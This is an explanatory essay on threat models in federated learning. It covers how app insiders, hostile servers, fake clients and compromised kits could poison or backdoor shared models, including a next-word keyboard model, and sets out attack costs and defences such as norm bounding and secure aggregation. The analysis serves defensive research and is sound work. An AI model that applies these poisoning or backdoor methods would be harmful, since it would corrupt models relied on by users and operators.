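# App insiders and attacker-controlled servers in federated learning

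## How federated learning works inside an app, and whom it trusts

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, known as clients. A central server sends out the current model, each client improves its copy using its own data and uploads only the resulting changes, and the server combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and acknowledged that clients still have to place some trust in the server.

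Much of what outsiders know about large deployments comes from Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which had over a billion installs in 2018, according to that year's *Applied Federated Learning*. Keyboards suit federated learning well because the text people type is the best training data for predicting their next word, and few people would want a company to collect it.

### One round on a phone keyboard

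Training proceeds in rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how a round runs in Google's production system. Android starts the training software only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, which happens mostly at night. The phone then checks in with the server and names the learning problem it can work on, without identifying its user. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during the same window. The server picks a random subset, typically a few hundred, as the cohort for that round and tells the others when to try again. Because 6 to 10% of phones drop out during a round, the server usually selects 130% of the number it needs.

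Each phone in the cohort downloads the current model and a plan. The plan contains a training program, with instructions on which stored examples to use and how many passes to make over them, so the server supplies the training procedure as well as the model. Google checks plans on its own server, which accepts one for deployment only if it comes from auditable, peer-reviewed code and passes a set of tests.

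The phone trains its copy of the model on text its owner has typed and uploads the resulting changes to the model. The server adds up the changes in memory as they arrive and ignores phones that report too late. If too few report, it abandons the round. Otherwise it averages the changes, applies the average to the model and starts again with a new group of phones. Gboard's next-word model, with about 1.4 million parameters, needed 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each. Over five days it learned from 600 million sentences held by 1.5 million users. Users never see predictions from the half-trained versions. The trained model's first suggestion matched the word typed 16.4% of the time, against 13.0% for the older statistical model.

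### The formulas

Write wₜ for the model at the start of round t; it is simply a long list of numbers. Client k starts from w = wₜ, splits its data into batches, and for each batch b takes a small step:

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the batch. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client steps the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. After a fixed number of passes over its data the client holds a local model wₖ. Its update is the difference from the model it received:

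Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ

The server then takes a weighted average of the cohort's updates and moves the shared model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₛ Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The weight nₖ / n is the client's share of the training examples in the cohort, and ηₛ is the server's learning rate. Reddi, Charles and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) that the original algorithm, Federated Averaging, is the special case where ηₛ equals 1. According to *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019), Gboard's next-word model also used a server learning rate of 1, but with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next.

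Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 sentences, and for one parameter they propose changes of +0.2, 0 and −0.1. The weighted average is 0.02 + 0 − 0.06, so the parameter falls by 0.04. The server cannot directly check whether honest training produced the +0.2, because it never receives the sentences, and the formula does not limit the size of a proposed change. The phones cannot check the server either. Each phone has only its own update and any model it receives in a later round, which is not enough to determine whether the server averaged the updates at all.

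### Phones and institutions

The same scheme runs at two very different scales, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo. In cross-silo training, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, banks or drug companies. Their identities are known, they are almost always online, and they can take part in every round.

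Federated learning in apps with a large user base is cross-device, meaning that it trains on phones or other consumer devices, usually from a population of a million to ten billion. Each round involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and a full training run takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. The server does not address a phone by a persistent identifier, and a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task. An attacker therefore gains less from controlling one phone among a hundred million, which may never be selected for a round, than from controlling one of ten hospitals that train a model together, which can do great harm in every round.

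### Three grades of server

An honest server follows the protocol and does not try to learn about individual users. An honest-but-curious server also follows the protocol, but studies everything it receives. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), an attacker in this position can store and analyse all the data that reaches the server, but cannot write and deploy new code there. A malicious server departs from the protocol whenever that helps the attacker. By these definitions, someone who can deploy code to the server and is willing to abuse that power already counts as malicious, even if they seem only to observe at first.

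Research on poisoning, the sending of false data or updates to damage or steer the model, mostly assumes that the server is honest. In the benchmark *SoK* (2025), some clients are hostile and the server runs the defence against them. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can act only by sending false client updates. Avent and colleagues mention that an attacker who compromised the server could easily poison the model, but they set the case aside because, they argue, methods for proving the integrity of training are much the same in federated learning as in an ordinary data centre. An honest server is a hard assumption to avoid in this research, because a filter for bad updates gives no protection if the attacker runs it.

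Privacy researchers worry instead about the server, because it receives the updates. McMahan and colleagues noted that in a model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words its user has entered. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) attacked the kind of next-word model that Gboard uses and recovered typed words with high accuracy, often in the right order. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. Most deployed protections are designed for an honest-but-curious server, and Daly and colleagues list strong protection against a malicious one as a goal for the next generation of systems.

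An attacker who holds the server and many clients at once therefore fits neither body of work neatly.

### Who can see and change what

Avent and colleagues sort attackers by their point of access. They use "root access" to mean full administrative control of a machine, whether granted by design or gained by breaking in.

| Access point | Who has it | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
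| Client | Someone with root access to the device | All messages from the server, including intermediate models, in rounds the device joins | The training process, if malicious; nothing, if honest-but-curious |
| Server | Someone with root access to the server | All messages to the server, including updates, in every round | The training process, if malicious; nothing, if honest-but-curious |
| Output models | Engineers and analysts | Possibly many results, such as intermediate models from several training runs | No power to change training listed |
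| Deployed model | The rest of the world | The model's answers, or its parameters too on a fully compromised device | No power to change training listed |

For clients and servers alike, special hardware that shields a running program from the machine's operator can narrow both columns.

The rows can overlap, and the same paper considers an adversary who watches the server while controlling some fraction of the clients. But no row covers a person who writes or releases the app. Engineers appear only as people who read finished or intermediate models, and an adversary gains access to clients one device at a time.

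Google keeps some of these positions apart. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a separate team owns the federated learning service that Gboard uses. Engineers with the right permissions can open the model after each round's aggregation, but Google protects individual updates with access controls, code review and a rule that several people must authorise sensitive actions. This separation is an organisational choice that the training algorithm doesn't require, and an app developer could have the same few people run both the client code and the server.

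### Poisoning, secure aggregation, differential privacy and fake clients

An attacker can poison a federated model by corrupting the examples on a client and letting training run normally (data poisoning), or by writing the client's update directly (model poisoning). *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that model poisoning is stronger because the update need not resemble anything that ordinary training would produce. The attacker may aim to make the model worse overall (an untargeted attack) or wrong only on chosen inputs (a targeted attack). The usual targeted attack is a backdoor. For example, an attacker might teach an image model to label green cars as birds whenever a small mark appears in the picture. The main family of defences, robust aggregation, replaces the plain average with rules that limit the influence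 of outliers, though a careful attacker can craft updates that do not stand out. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offered such rules. Many published attacks need 20 to 50% of clients to be hostile, which suggests an attacker with access to the app.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the cohort's updates without seeing any one of them. In its simplest form, two clients agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so each upload looks like noise but the random number cancels in the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues' version takes four exchanges with the server. Clients set up shared secrets in the first two, upload masked updates in the third, and in the fourth reveal just enough for the server to unmask the total, even if some phones have dropped out. The set-up is the weak point, because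 phones have no independent channel to one another and must exchange keys through the server. Zhang and colleagues claim the guarantee only when the server and a sufficiently large number of clients follow the protocol honestly. Masking also makes training less robust, because a server that cannot inspect individual updates cannot easily throw out the bad ones.

Even a sum can give away something about one person, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. Take any two datasets that differ only in one user's data, D and D′, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

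P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

with δ a very small allowance for failure. A smaller epsilon means that the two cases are harder to tell apart. In practice the system first caps the size of each client's update, then adds noise large enough to blur any one client's effect. Daly and colleagues report epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models. The range is wider than it looks: the factor e^ε is about 2.7 at one end and nearly 900,000 at the other, although it bounds the worst case and actual leakage may be far smaller. Those figures also hold only if the server honestly adds the noise. Distributed differential privacy moves the noise to the clients, each of which adds a share before secure aggregation. In the cross-device systems that Daly and colleagues discuss, however, that noise was too small to give a meaningful formal guarantee, and Google checked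 the protection by experiment instead.

A fake client, or Sybil, is an identity that the attacker invents, with no real user behind it. Fake clients and hijacked real devices are the two kinds of controlled clients, meaning clients whose messages the attacker chooses. Fake clients are attractive for poisoning because they take less effort to obtain than hijacked devices. *XFED* (2026) points to recent attacks that use them to reach about 20% of participants without hijacking an unrealistically large number of real devices. Google's system tries to keep fake clients out with remote attestation, a signed statement from the device that it is genuine and runs the genuine app. But the server checks these statements, so attestation does little to protect users from a hostile server, which could fill a cohort with its own fake clients or favour devices it already controls. If the server knows every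 update in the sum except one, it can subtract the known updates and read the remaining one, even with secure aggregation.

### Two meanings of "insider"

Surveys of federated learning often use "insider" for anyone who takes part in training. In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) count the server and all participants as insiders and reserve "outsider" for eavesdroppers on the network and users of the finished model.

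General security practice defines an insider differently. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. NIST's *insider*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, adds that the entity uses its authorised access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. The term "app insider" follows this general security usage and means someone who misuses legitimate access to an app's code, release process or server. An engineer who slips hostile code into the keyboard's next release is an app insider, even if no phone of their own ever joins a round. The owner of one tampered phone is not an app insider, although Lyu and colleagues would count them as an insider.

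## Why control of many clients points to an insider

Attack papers on federated learning commonly assume that 20 to 50% of the clients are hostile and that the server is honest. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that these two assumptions do not fit together in a large app. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. Their argument has three premises:

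1. The leading attacks assume an attacker with up to 25% of the clients, and the leading defences assume up to 50%.
2. An outsider has no realistic way to reach such a share in an app with a very large user base.
3. Someone who could reach it, such as an app insider, could probably put the server under their control as well.

If all three premises hold, an attacker who controls 10% or more of a large app's clients probably falls outside the literature's usual threat model, in which an honest server defends itself against hostile clients. The paper supports the second premise with a discussion of costs. It supports the third with only one sentence, which gives the app insider as an example but does not explain how one kind of access leads to the other.

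The threat model that the argument criticises was still in use in 2026. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* assumes that the server is honest and that fewer than half of the clients are hostile, and it leaves server compromise out of scope.

### The price of a quarter of the clients

To control 25% of Gboard's installations, which number about a billion, an attacker would need 250 million Android phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues price a cheap phone at about $25, so the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion. But newly bought phones would add to the existing users instead of replacing them, so the attacker would need 333 million phones, at $8.3 billion, to make up a quarter of the enlarged total.

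Controlling many clients also takes continuing work. For model poisoning, the attacker has to gain full control of each phone and keep it without being detected by anti-malware software or Android's own checks for tampered devices. Engineers have to work out how the app's training code behaves and update a hostile copy of it as the app changes. The attacker could instead rent a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team that can do this could also steal login details, commit ad or bank fraud, or spread ransomware.

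For an app with only 10,000 users, a quarter of the clients is 2,500 phones, which would cost $62,500 (about $83,000 if the attacker's phones are added to the existing 10,000). A competitor could pay that and might have a reason to. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a rival service could gain from lowering a model's accuracy by a few points, and that the victim might never notice because it has no benchmark for how good the model should have been.

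Even for a large app, counting every installation probably overstates the attacker's hardware cost. The server picks only from the phones checked in at the time, perhaps tens of thousands. The attacker could keep hostile phones permanently on charge and checking in, so they would make up a much larger share of that pool than of all installations. If 30,000 honest phones are checked in, 10,000 hostile ones would make up a quarter of the pool, for $250,000 in hardware. The server could limit how often each phone takes part, but that is hard to enforce without a lasting identifier for each device. So for a large app, the main obstacle may be getting the tampered phones through remote attestation rather than paying for them.

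### What a small share of clients can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues propose much lower limits for an outsider, of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker only has to feed false examples to an unmodified app, whereas model poisoning requires breaking into the phone. Both limits are informed judgements rather than counts of hijacked phones, and they come from surveys and from discussions among specialists in federated learning.

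For an app with a billion users, the ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% are a million phones and 100,000 phones. For an app with 10,000 users, they are ten phones and one. The paper's range for cross-device training starts at about a thousand clients. At that size, 0.01% is a tenth of a phone, so anyone who tampers with their own phone already exceeds that ceiling.

The paper tested what attackers within these limits could achieve by simulating training on three public datasets: handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). The server picked 25 or 50 clients at random in each round. All the attacks were untargeted.

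In the data poisoning attack, hostile clients trained on large amounts of mislabelled data. In the model poisoning attack, they trained to increase the loss, then scaled the resulting update to have as much effect as the server's aggregation rule allowed. An attacker who writes the update directly can send values that no data could produce. For example, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, but the attacker can replace it with any number.

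With a plain average and no defence, the paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction does not match its results section, which gives a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 from model poisoning. It is also unclear what the last column measures for CIFAR10 and Purchase, because 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 clients is less than one client.

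The paper attributes the small losses to random selection, because most cohorts contain no hostile clients when they are this rare. Random selection protects an undefended average less than the table suggests. Against a plain average, the attacker can multiply a harmful update by as much as 10²⁰, and one such update ruins the model. In the FEMNIST simulation, three or four hostile clients among 34,000 would enter a cohort about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in a run of 500. The paper scores each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so a model that trained well for 200 rounds and then collapsed would still score well. A production run is longer and uses larger cohorts. With 300 phones in each of 3,000 rounds, the same 0.01% share of hostile clients would put a hostile phone into about 90 rounds.

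A simple defence changes this. Norm bounding caps the length of every update before averaging. If Δ is the update, ‖Δ‖ its length and τ the cap, the server uses

Δ · min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

Norm bounding leaves an update unchanged if it is shorter than the cap τ, and otherwise shrinks it to length τ without changing its direction. With norm bounding or either of two more elaborate rules, every attack within the practical ranges reduced accuracy by at most 1 point on all three datasets. With 1% hostile clients, accuracy still fell by less than 1 point in most settings. In a 5,000-round test of model poisoning with 0.1% hostile clients, ten times the paper's own ceiling, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

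In the experiments, limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning. Honest clients in the FEMNIST simulation held about 20 examples each, while the hostile ones in the strongest attack trained on 20,000.

The 2021 result is therefore reassuring, at least for attacks on overall accuracy, when an outsider controls very few clients, the server is honest and norm bounding caps the size of updates. It does not extend to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which a single hostile client made a model misclassify one chosen example every time, and another in which a backdoor in a next-word model worked more than 90% of the time. The result also does not extend to an attacker with a tenth of the clients, against whom norm bounding is much less effective.

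### Cheaper ways to reach a large share

The cost argument holds only if the attacker needs real phones. Free Android emulators let one machine pose as many devices, each acting as a fake client. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the price and effect of fake and hijacked clients. They also tested a hybrid attacker who hijacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the synthetic images to make many fake clients more convincing.

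Their cost example involves internet-connected cameras and routers. They assume that an attacker can rent control of a hijacked device for $1, and that one in a hundred such devices runs the target app. A fake client can use any device and costs $1, while a real client costs $100, because the attacker has to go through a hundred devices to find it. On CIFAR10, with 1,000 original clients and a server that took the median of the updates instead of the mean, accuracy without an attack was 76.1%. The attacks had these effects:

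| Attacker | Cost at 10% of clients | Accuracy | Cost at 20% of clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | $112 | 49.0% | $251 | 32.8% |
| One hijacked client, the rest fake | $111 | 33.5% | $250 | 13.3% |
| Five hijacked clients, the rest fake | $500 | 33.5% | $500 | 11.5% |
| Hijacked clients only | $10,000 | 33.1% | $20,000 | 10.6% |

CIFAR10 has ten classes, so random guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. At a 10% share, one real client and 110 fakes did almost as much damage as 100 real clients, for about a ninetieth of the price. The real client held only one picture of an aeroplane and no examples of three classes.

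Norm bounding did not prevent large losses of accuracy at this scale. Even with a tight cap on update size, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 52.5% when a tenth of the clients were fake, and to 41.7% when they were hijacked instead. With Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, accuracy fell only 1.3 points when the fake clients knew nothing about the real data, but 35 points against the hybrid attacker with one real client.

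The prices are assumptions, not market data, and the damage depends heavily on the task. On FEMNIST with the median rule, fake clients at a 10% share cost $378 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Even so, the comparison shows that the $25 price of a phone overstates the attacker's cost per client when an app cannot tell real clients from fake ones. If an app has N honest clients, an attacker needs sN / (1 − s) fakes to make up a share s of the total. To control a quarter of the clients in an app with 10,000 honest users, the attacker needs 3,333 fakes, which cost about $3,300 at Mozaffari and colleagues' price.

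Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system already keeps fake clients away, and say that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Apple's Siri can resist large numbers of fake clients, but think that apps built on third-party code may not. An attacker's control of a large share of clients therefore suggests an insider only if the app checks its clients well; otherwise, fake clients are the simpler explanation.

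A compromised software kit is a different kind of exception. Apps routinely include kits written by other companies, such as those for advertising or analytics, and the same kit may run inside many apps. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention compromised kits only as a way to build a botnet. In their scenario, the attacker takes over a popular app or kit, exploits unpatched security holes in the phones it reaches, and stays on them. If the kit is inside the target app itself, the attacker may not need those holes, because the hostile code arrives as part of a genuine release. Someone at the kit's supplier, or someone who broke into the supplier, could then control most of the app's clients while the app's own server stayed honest. This directly contradicts the third premise, unless the supplier also runs the training server.

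In cross-silo training, a large share of clients may mean only one or two organisations. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulates 12 vendors, of which about eight take part in each round. Up to 20% of the participants are compromised, which amounts to one or two companies. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), agencies jointly train a model to spot unusual events in surveillance video, and the attacker controls exactly one agency and has no control over the server.

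Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unrealistic in federated learning between organisations, because contracts bind the members, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, which is harder than stealing its data once. They tested only data poisoning in this setting, and it had no effect even when the server simply averaged the updates. But an employee of a member organisation does not have to break in. That employee is an insider at the client and has no special access to the server, so a high share of hostile members is weak evidence of who controls the server.

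### What later researchers call practical

Later papers have followed the call for realistic conditions but assume much larger shares of hostile clients. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) allows up to 10% for data poisoning in a table of practical settings credited to the 2021 paper, whose ceiling was 0.1%. Chen and colleagues, in a 2026 study of federated learning "in the wild", treat 1 to 10% as practical. For an app with a billion installations, 1% is ten million phones, which would cost $250 million at $25 each.

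*BadSampler* also describes an attacker who is oddly part insider and part outsider. The attack doesn't alter the user's data. It changes only which examples the phone trains on, favouring those that are hard for the model, so that the model gradually gets worse at everything else. According to the paper, the hostile code enters "through system development or maintenance", which is how an insider would introduce it. Yet the attacker controls at most 10% of the clients, a limit that makes sense for an outsider collecting phones but not for someone who can change the code that every phone runs.

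Despite its title, the study by Chen and colleagues is a simulation. They trained models on images, text and tables with 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random each round. They tested six backdoor attacks under ideal conditions, with evenly spread data, equal devices and reliable connections, and under practical ones, with uneven data, slower devices and clients that dropped out. The server used a plain average with no defence against poisoning. The researchers measured how often the backdoor worked over the last tenth of training, because a high score in the final round can be a fluke.

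In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended on the attack and the data. On one tabular dataset, an attack that hides its backdoor in unusual inputs stayed effective while three others did poorly. On another, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded often at one particular share of hostile clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at that share, which would reveal the attack. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding more hostile clients did not reliably make the attacks more effective.

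Chen and colleagues also show how much easier earlier papers made the attack by letting the attacker take part on a fixed schedule. By their calculation, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four hostile clients in a cohort of ten must control 71 of the 100 clients. A given client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked for five particular rounds in a row. Both obstacles exist only because an honest server picks the clients at random, so a malicious server could avoid them by choosing the clients itself.

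The study supports the view that earlier work exaggerated what outsiders can do, but it does not affect most of the 2021 argument. It omits results for untargeted attacks, the only kind that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, and it does not consider an insider or a hostile server. With 100 clients, it also cannot test any share below 1%. It does show that some backdoors work with a few per cent of the clients, so finding a backdoor in a model does not show that the attacker had a large share, let alone that an insider put it there.

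### Whether one attacker is likely to hold both

The inference from controlling the clients to controlling the server is weakest in a company that gives the two to separate teams, as Google does with Gboard. A keyboard engineer who got hostile code through review and into a release might control most of the clients but have no access to the server. This attacker nominally fits the usual threat model, since the server is honest, but their share of the clients could approach 100%, and robust aggregation cannot help when hostile clients are the majority. The third premise is much more likely to hold in a small company where the same few people write the app and run the server.

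The inference from control of the server to control of the clients is stronger than the reverse. An attacker who controls what the server sends already has a great deal of influence over what the clients do when the server supplies the training program, as it does in Google's design.

The 2019 survey of open problems, which sorted attackers by access point, did not settle whether an adversary is likely to compromise both the server and many devices, or whether it is usually enough to assume one or the other. The answer depends on whether the two compromises are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance in a given year. The chance of both is then 1 in 10,000 if they need separate break-ins, but 1 in 100 if the same access allows both. The first figure may be roughly right for an outsider who collects phones and then has to attack a well-guarded data centre, while the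 second applies to an insider with control over both the app and the server.

Designers of protective systems make different assumptions about what an attacker controls. *BlindFL* (2025), which encrypts updates so that the server can combine them without reading them, assumes an adversary with access to either the server or some of the clients. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that clients may collude with one another but not with the server. Its stated reason is that such servers tend to be run by large organisations, which are regulated much more heavily than individual and possibly anonymous clients.

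That point is reasonable for a company, but it applies less to an employee who is breaking the company's rules. The paper's appendix drops the assumption and lets the server collude with every client except one. For a baseline that relies on differential privacy alone, the privacy guarantee stays the same, although the colluders now learn directly which clients are honest. The colluders all still follow the protocol and only pool what they see, whereas an insider who can replace the server's code does not have to follow the protocol.

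*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) considers an adversary closer to an insider, one that may corrupt the server and a fraction γ of all clients. The fraction is measured across the whole population rather than within each cohort because a hostile server could gather the clients it controls into a single cohort. The protection still depends on γ staying below a fixed limit, which is plausible when an attacker has to acquire devices one by one. If the attacker can change the app, one release could reach nearly every user and bring γ close to 1.

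The 2019 survey suggested that a server could be left able to break the protocol if others would very likely detect it and the organisation would then lose trust or money, or face legal trouble. This deters organisations that want to keep their users. An insider already acting against the organisation may not care about its reputation, and may expect someone else to be blamed.

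## How access to an app becomes control of its clients and its server

Running federated learning inside an app involves several jobs. Engineers write the client code, release managers sign and publish it, model engineers define the training tasks, and operators run the server. Other staff register devices or decide whether a new model is ready to launch. A large company may give each job to a separate team, while two or three people may do them all at a small one. The table shows what someone with each kind of access could do by misusing it if no one intervened.

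| Access | What the holder can change | Share of clients | Power over the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client code | What the app reads, how it trains, what it uploads | Every phone that installs the altered release | None by itself |
| Release signing | Which build users receive, and when | Up to all installations | None by itself |
| Remote configuration | Settings of apps already installed | Any chosen group, up to all | None by itself |
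| Training tasks | The training program, cohort size and learning rate | Phones that the server assigns to the task | Partial |
| Server operation | Which phones take part, what they receive, how updates combine | Every phone that checks in, within what its app allows | Full |
| Keys and device registration | Which identities the server accepts | As many fake clients as the holder admits | None, unless the holder also issues the server's credentials |
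| Model evaluation | Which model passes and launches | None, though the launched model reaches all users | None over training |
| Supply of a software kit | Code inside every app that includes the kit | Up to all installations of those apps | Full if the supplier also runs the training server |

Client code gives the most direct access to private data, because the training code has to read what the user has typed to learn from it. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operating system's access controls do not protect data once an app has permission to read it. An altered app could upload the text, leave out the noise that differential privacy requires, or send an update the attacker wrote in advance. The app also generates the secrets behind secure aggregation's masks, so an altered version could leak those secrets.

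Altered client code leaves evidence on users' own devices. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's older system, in which a phone's owner could, with substantial effort, inspect the installed program to see whether it applied protections such as secure aggregation. The owner could not verify what the server ran.

A phone accepts an update because it carries the developer's signature, which shows where the update came from but not what the code does. Someone who controls signing chooses which builds users get, but still needs a hostile build to sign. Remote configuration can change an app's behavior without a new build. Many apps fetch settings from the company after installation, and these settings can turn features on or off for a particular country, phone model or percentage of users. Someone who controls the settings can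 change only what the installed code already allows, but that may include which data the app trains on or how often it checks in with the server.

Model engineers get their influence from the tasks they write. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues described, engineers supplied the training functions and set the learning rate and the number of devices per round. A task had to pass tests before deployment, but the engineers provided the test data and expected results themselves. Such tests are good at detecting mistakes but much less likely to detect malicious intent, so colleagues who review the code have to look for it. In Google's newer system, the party that writes a training program is often the one that starts it, while a separate party operates the underlying infrastructure.

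A server operator decides what the phones receive. *No More Guessing* (2026), which studies a malicious server, assumes that clients apply any model parameters they receive without checking them, and that the server can't add layers to the model or rewire it. If the server also supplies the training program, as in Google's 2019 design, the operator may be able to make those changes. The app still limits what the operator can do, because an unaltered app will not upload a user's photographs if it contains no code for doing so.

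Device registration determines which devices count as clients. *Project Florida* (2023) describes a training platform in which each device must present an attestation certificate covering its hardware, software and configuration. An outside service verifies the certificate, and the platform's authentication service then decides whether the device meets the criteria. Someone who could loosen those criteria could let in fake clients. *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022) describes a toolkit for training between organisations, with a provisioning system that creates the credentials for secure connections. If such a system issues credentials to both clients and server, its administrator could also set up an impostor server that the clients would accept.

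Evaluators control no clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the usual sequence, in which engineers train several variations of a model, choose a good one, check it by hand and try it on some devices while others keep the old version. A dishonest evaluator could approve a damaged model or choose tests that don't reveal the damage, and every user would then receive that model at launch.

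An outside supplier can hold several of these powers at once. *Project Florida* offers app developers a client kit for Python, Kotlin, Java, .NET, C++ and JavaScript, alongside its authentication service. If the supplier of such a kit also hosts the training server, its staff control client code, registration and server operation for every app that uses the kit. The app's own company may control little more than whether to include the kit. The supplier of an advertising kit may have its code on as many phones but gains no access to the training server.

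### An altered release in three stages

Suppose an app has 100 million installations and the company publishes a new version in stages, to 1%, then 10%, then 100% of them. An insider has altered the training code in this version. In each round the server picks 6,500 phones at random from all installations. If the release has reached a share p of them, the expected number of controlled clients in the cohort is

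6,500 × p

The actual number varies between rounds, with a standard deviation of about √(6,500 × p × (1 − p)).

| Release reaches | Controlled clients in total | Expected number in a cohort | Range in about 95% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 65 | 49 to 81 |
| 10% | 10 million | 650 | 602 to 698 |
| 100% | 100 million | 6,500 | 6,500 |

Even at 1%, the most cautious stage of an ordinary release, practically every cohort would include at least one controlled client. An outsider at the 0.01% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning would control 10,000 phones. On average, 0.65 of them would enter a cohort, and just over half of all rounds would include none. The insider would therefore control 100 times as many phones as the outsider, without buying or breaking into any.

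How much harm this allows depends on the server's defences. If the server caps each update at length τ and weights clients equally, an attacker who controls a fraction p of the clients can contribute at most p × τ to the average by pushing them all in one direction. That is 0.01τ at 1%, 0.1τ at 10% and τ at 100%. Small pushes can add up over hundreds of rounds, although honest clients' updates may counteract them. Once the release reaches more than half of the clients, robust aggregation can no longer rely on an honest majority.

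In practice, some users never update, so a release offered to everyone might reach 90 million phones, which would put about 5,850 controlled clients in each cohort. Phones that update promptly probably also spend the most time charging on Wi-Fi, which training requires, so the altered version could be over-represented in the early stages. If a task requires the newest version of the app, only phones with the altered release would qualify, and the 1% stage could supply the whole cohort, although the cohort would take longer to fill.

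### From the client code to the server

Companies that use federated learning usually control both the training app on people's devices and the server that combines the results. Sanjaya and colleagues build their threat model on this arrangement, with a single outside party owning both. From the user's point of view, that party is one potential attacker. An employee of the company may have much less power than the company.

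Control of the client code can lead to control of the server if the two share a repository, credentials or staff. If the company keeps app and server code in one repository and lets the same engineers change and approve both, anyone with that access can alter the server as well as the app. An automated build system may hold the keys for publishing the app and for deploying the server, so its administrator can do both without writing any code. In a start-up, the engineer who wrote the keyboard may also have access to the server because they are on call when it breaks.

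If different teams own the app and the server, each with its own approvals and deployment keys, an app engineer would need a second person's help or a separate break-in to reach the server. Separate teams offer less protection if one administrator can grant permissions in both, because that person can give themselves whatever access they lack.

Even an honest server gives the model little protection once the attacker writes most of the updates. The company's evaluation of the model may not reveal the damage. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues described, evaluation also ran on users' phones, so an altered app could report good scores for a bad model. To catch this, the company would need its own test data, or phones that it knows are running an unaltered build. An attacker who doesn't control the server still can't choose the cohorts, send different models to different users or falsify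 the server's records.

### Whether an insider needs federated learning

One objection is that someone who can ship hostile code to millions of phones has little reason to attack the training, because they could spy on users or sabotage the app directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues make a version of this point about outsiders who run a botnet. They note that an engineering team able to keep hostile training code working could instead make apps behave as if the model were poisoned. The point applies even more strongly to an insider, who already has access to the app.

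The objection is close to decisive for spying by someone who controls the client code. The insider can read the text before training starts, whereas reconstructing it later from an update would be less direct and produce a worse copy. The objection is nearly as strong for crude sabotage, since an insider who wants the keyboard to stop working can make it crash.

It is much weaker for people whose access lies elsewhere. A server operator in a company with separate teams cannot ship code to phones and has no permission to read what users type. Interfering with training may be that person's only way to read the text or change how the app behaves. Task authors, registration staff and evaluators are in a similar position. Training can also help someone who does control client code reach more users. An engineer whose altered release reached only 1% of phones could still influence a model that the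 company later gives to everyone.

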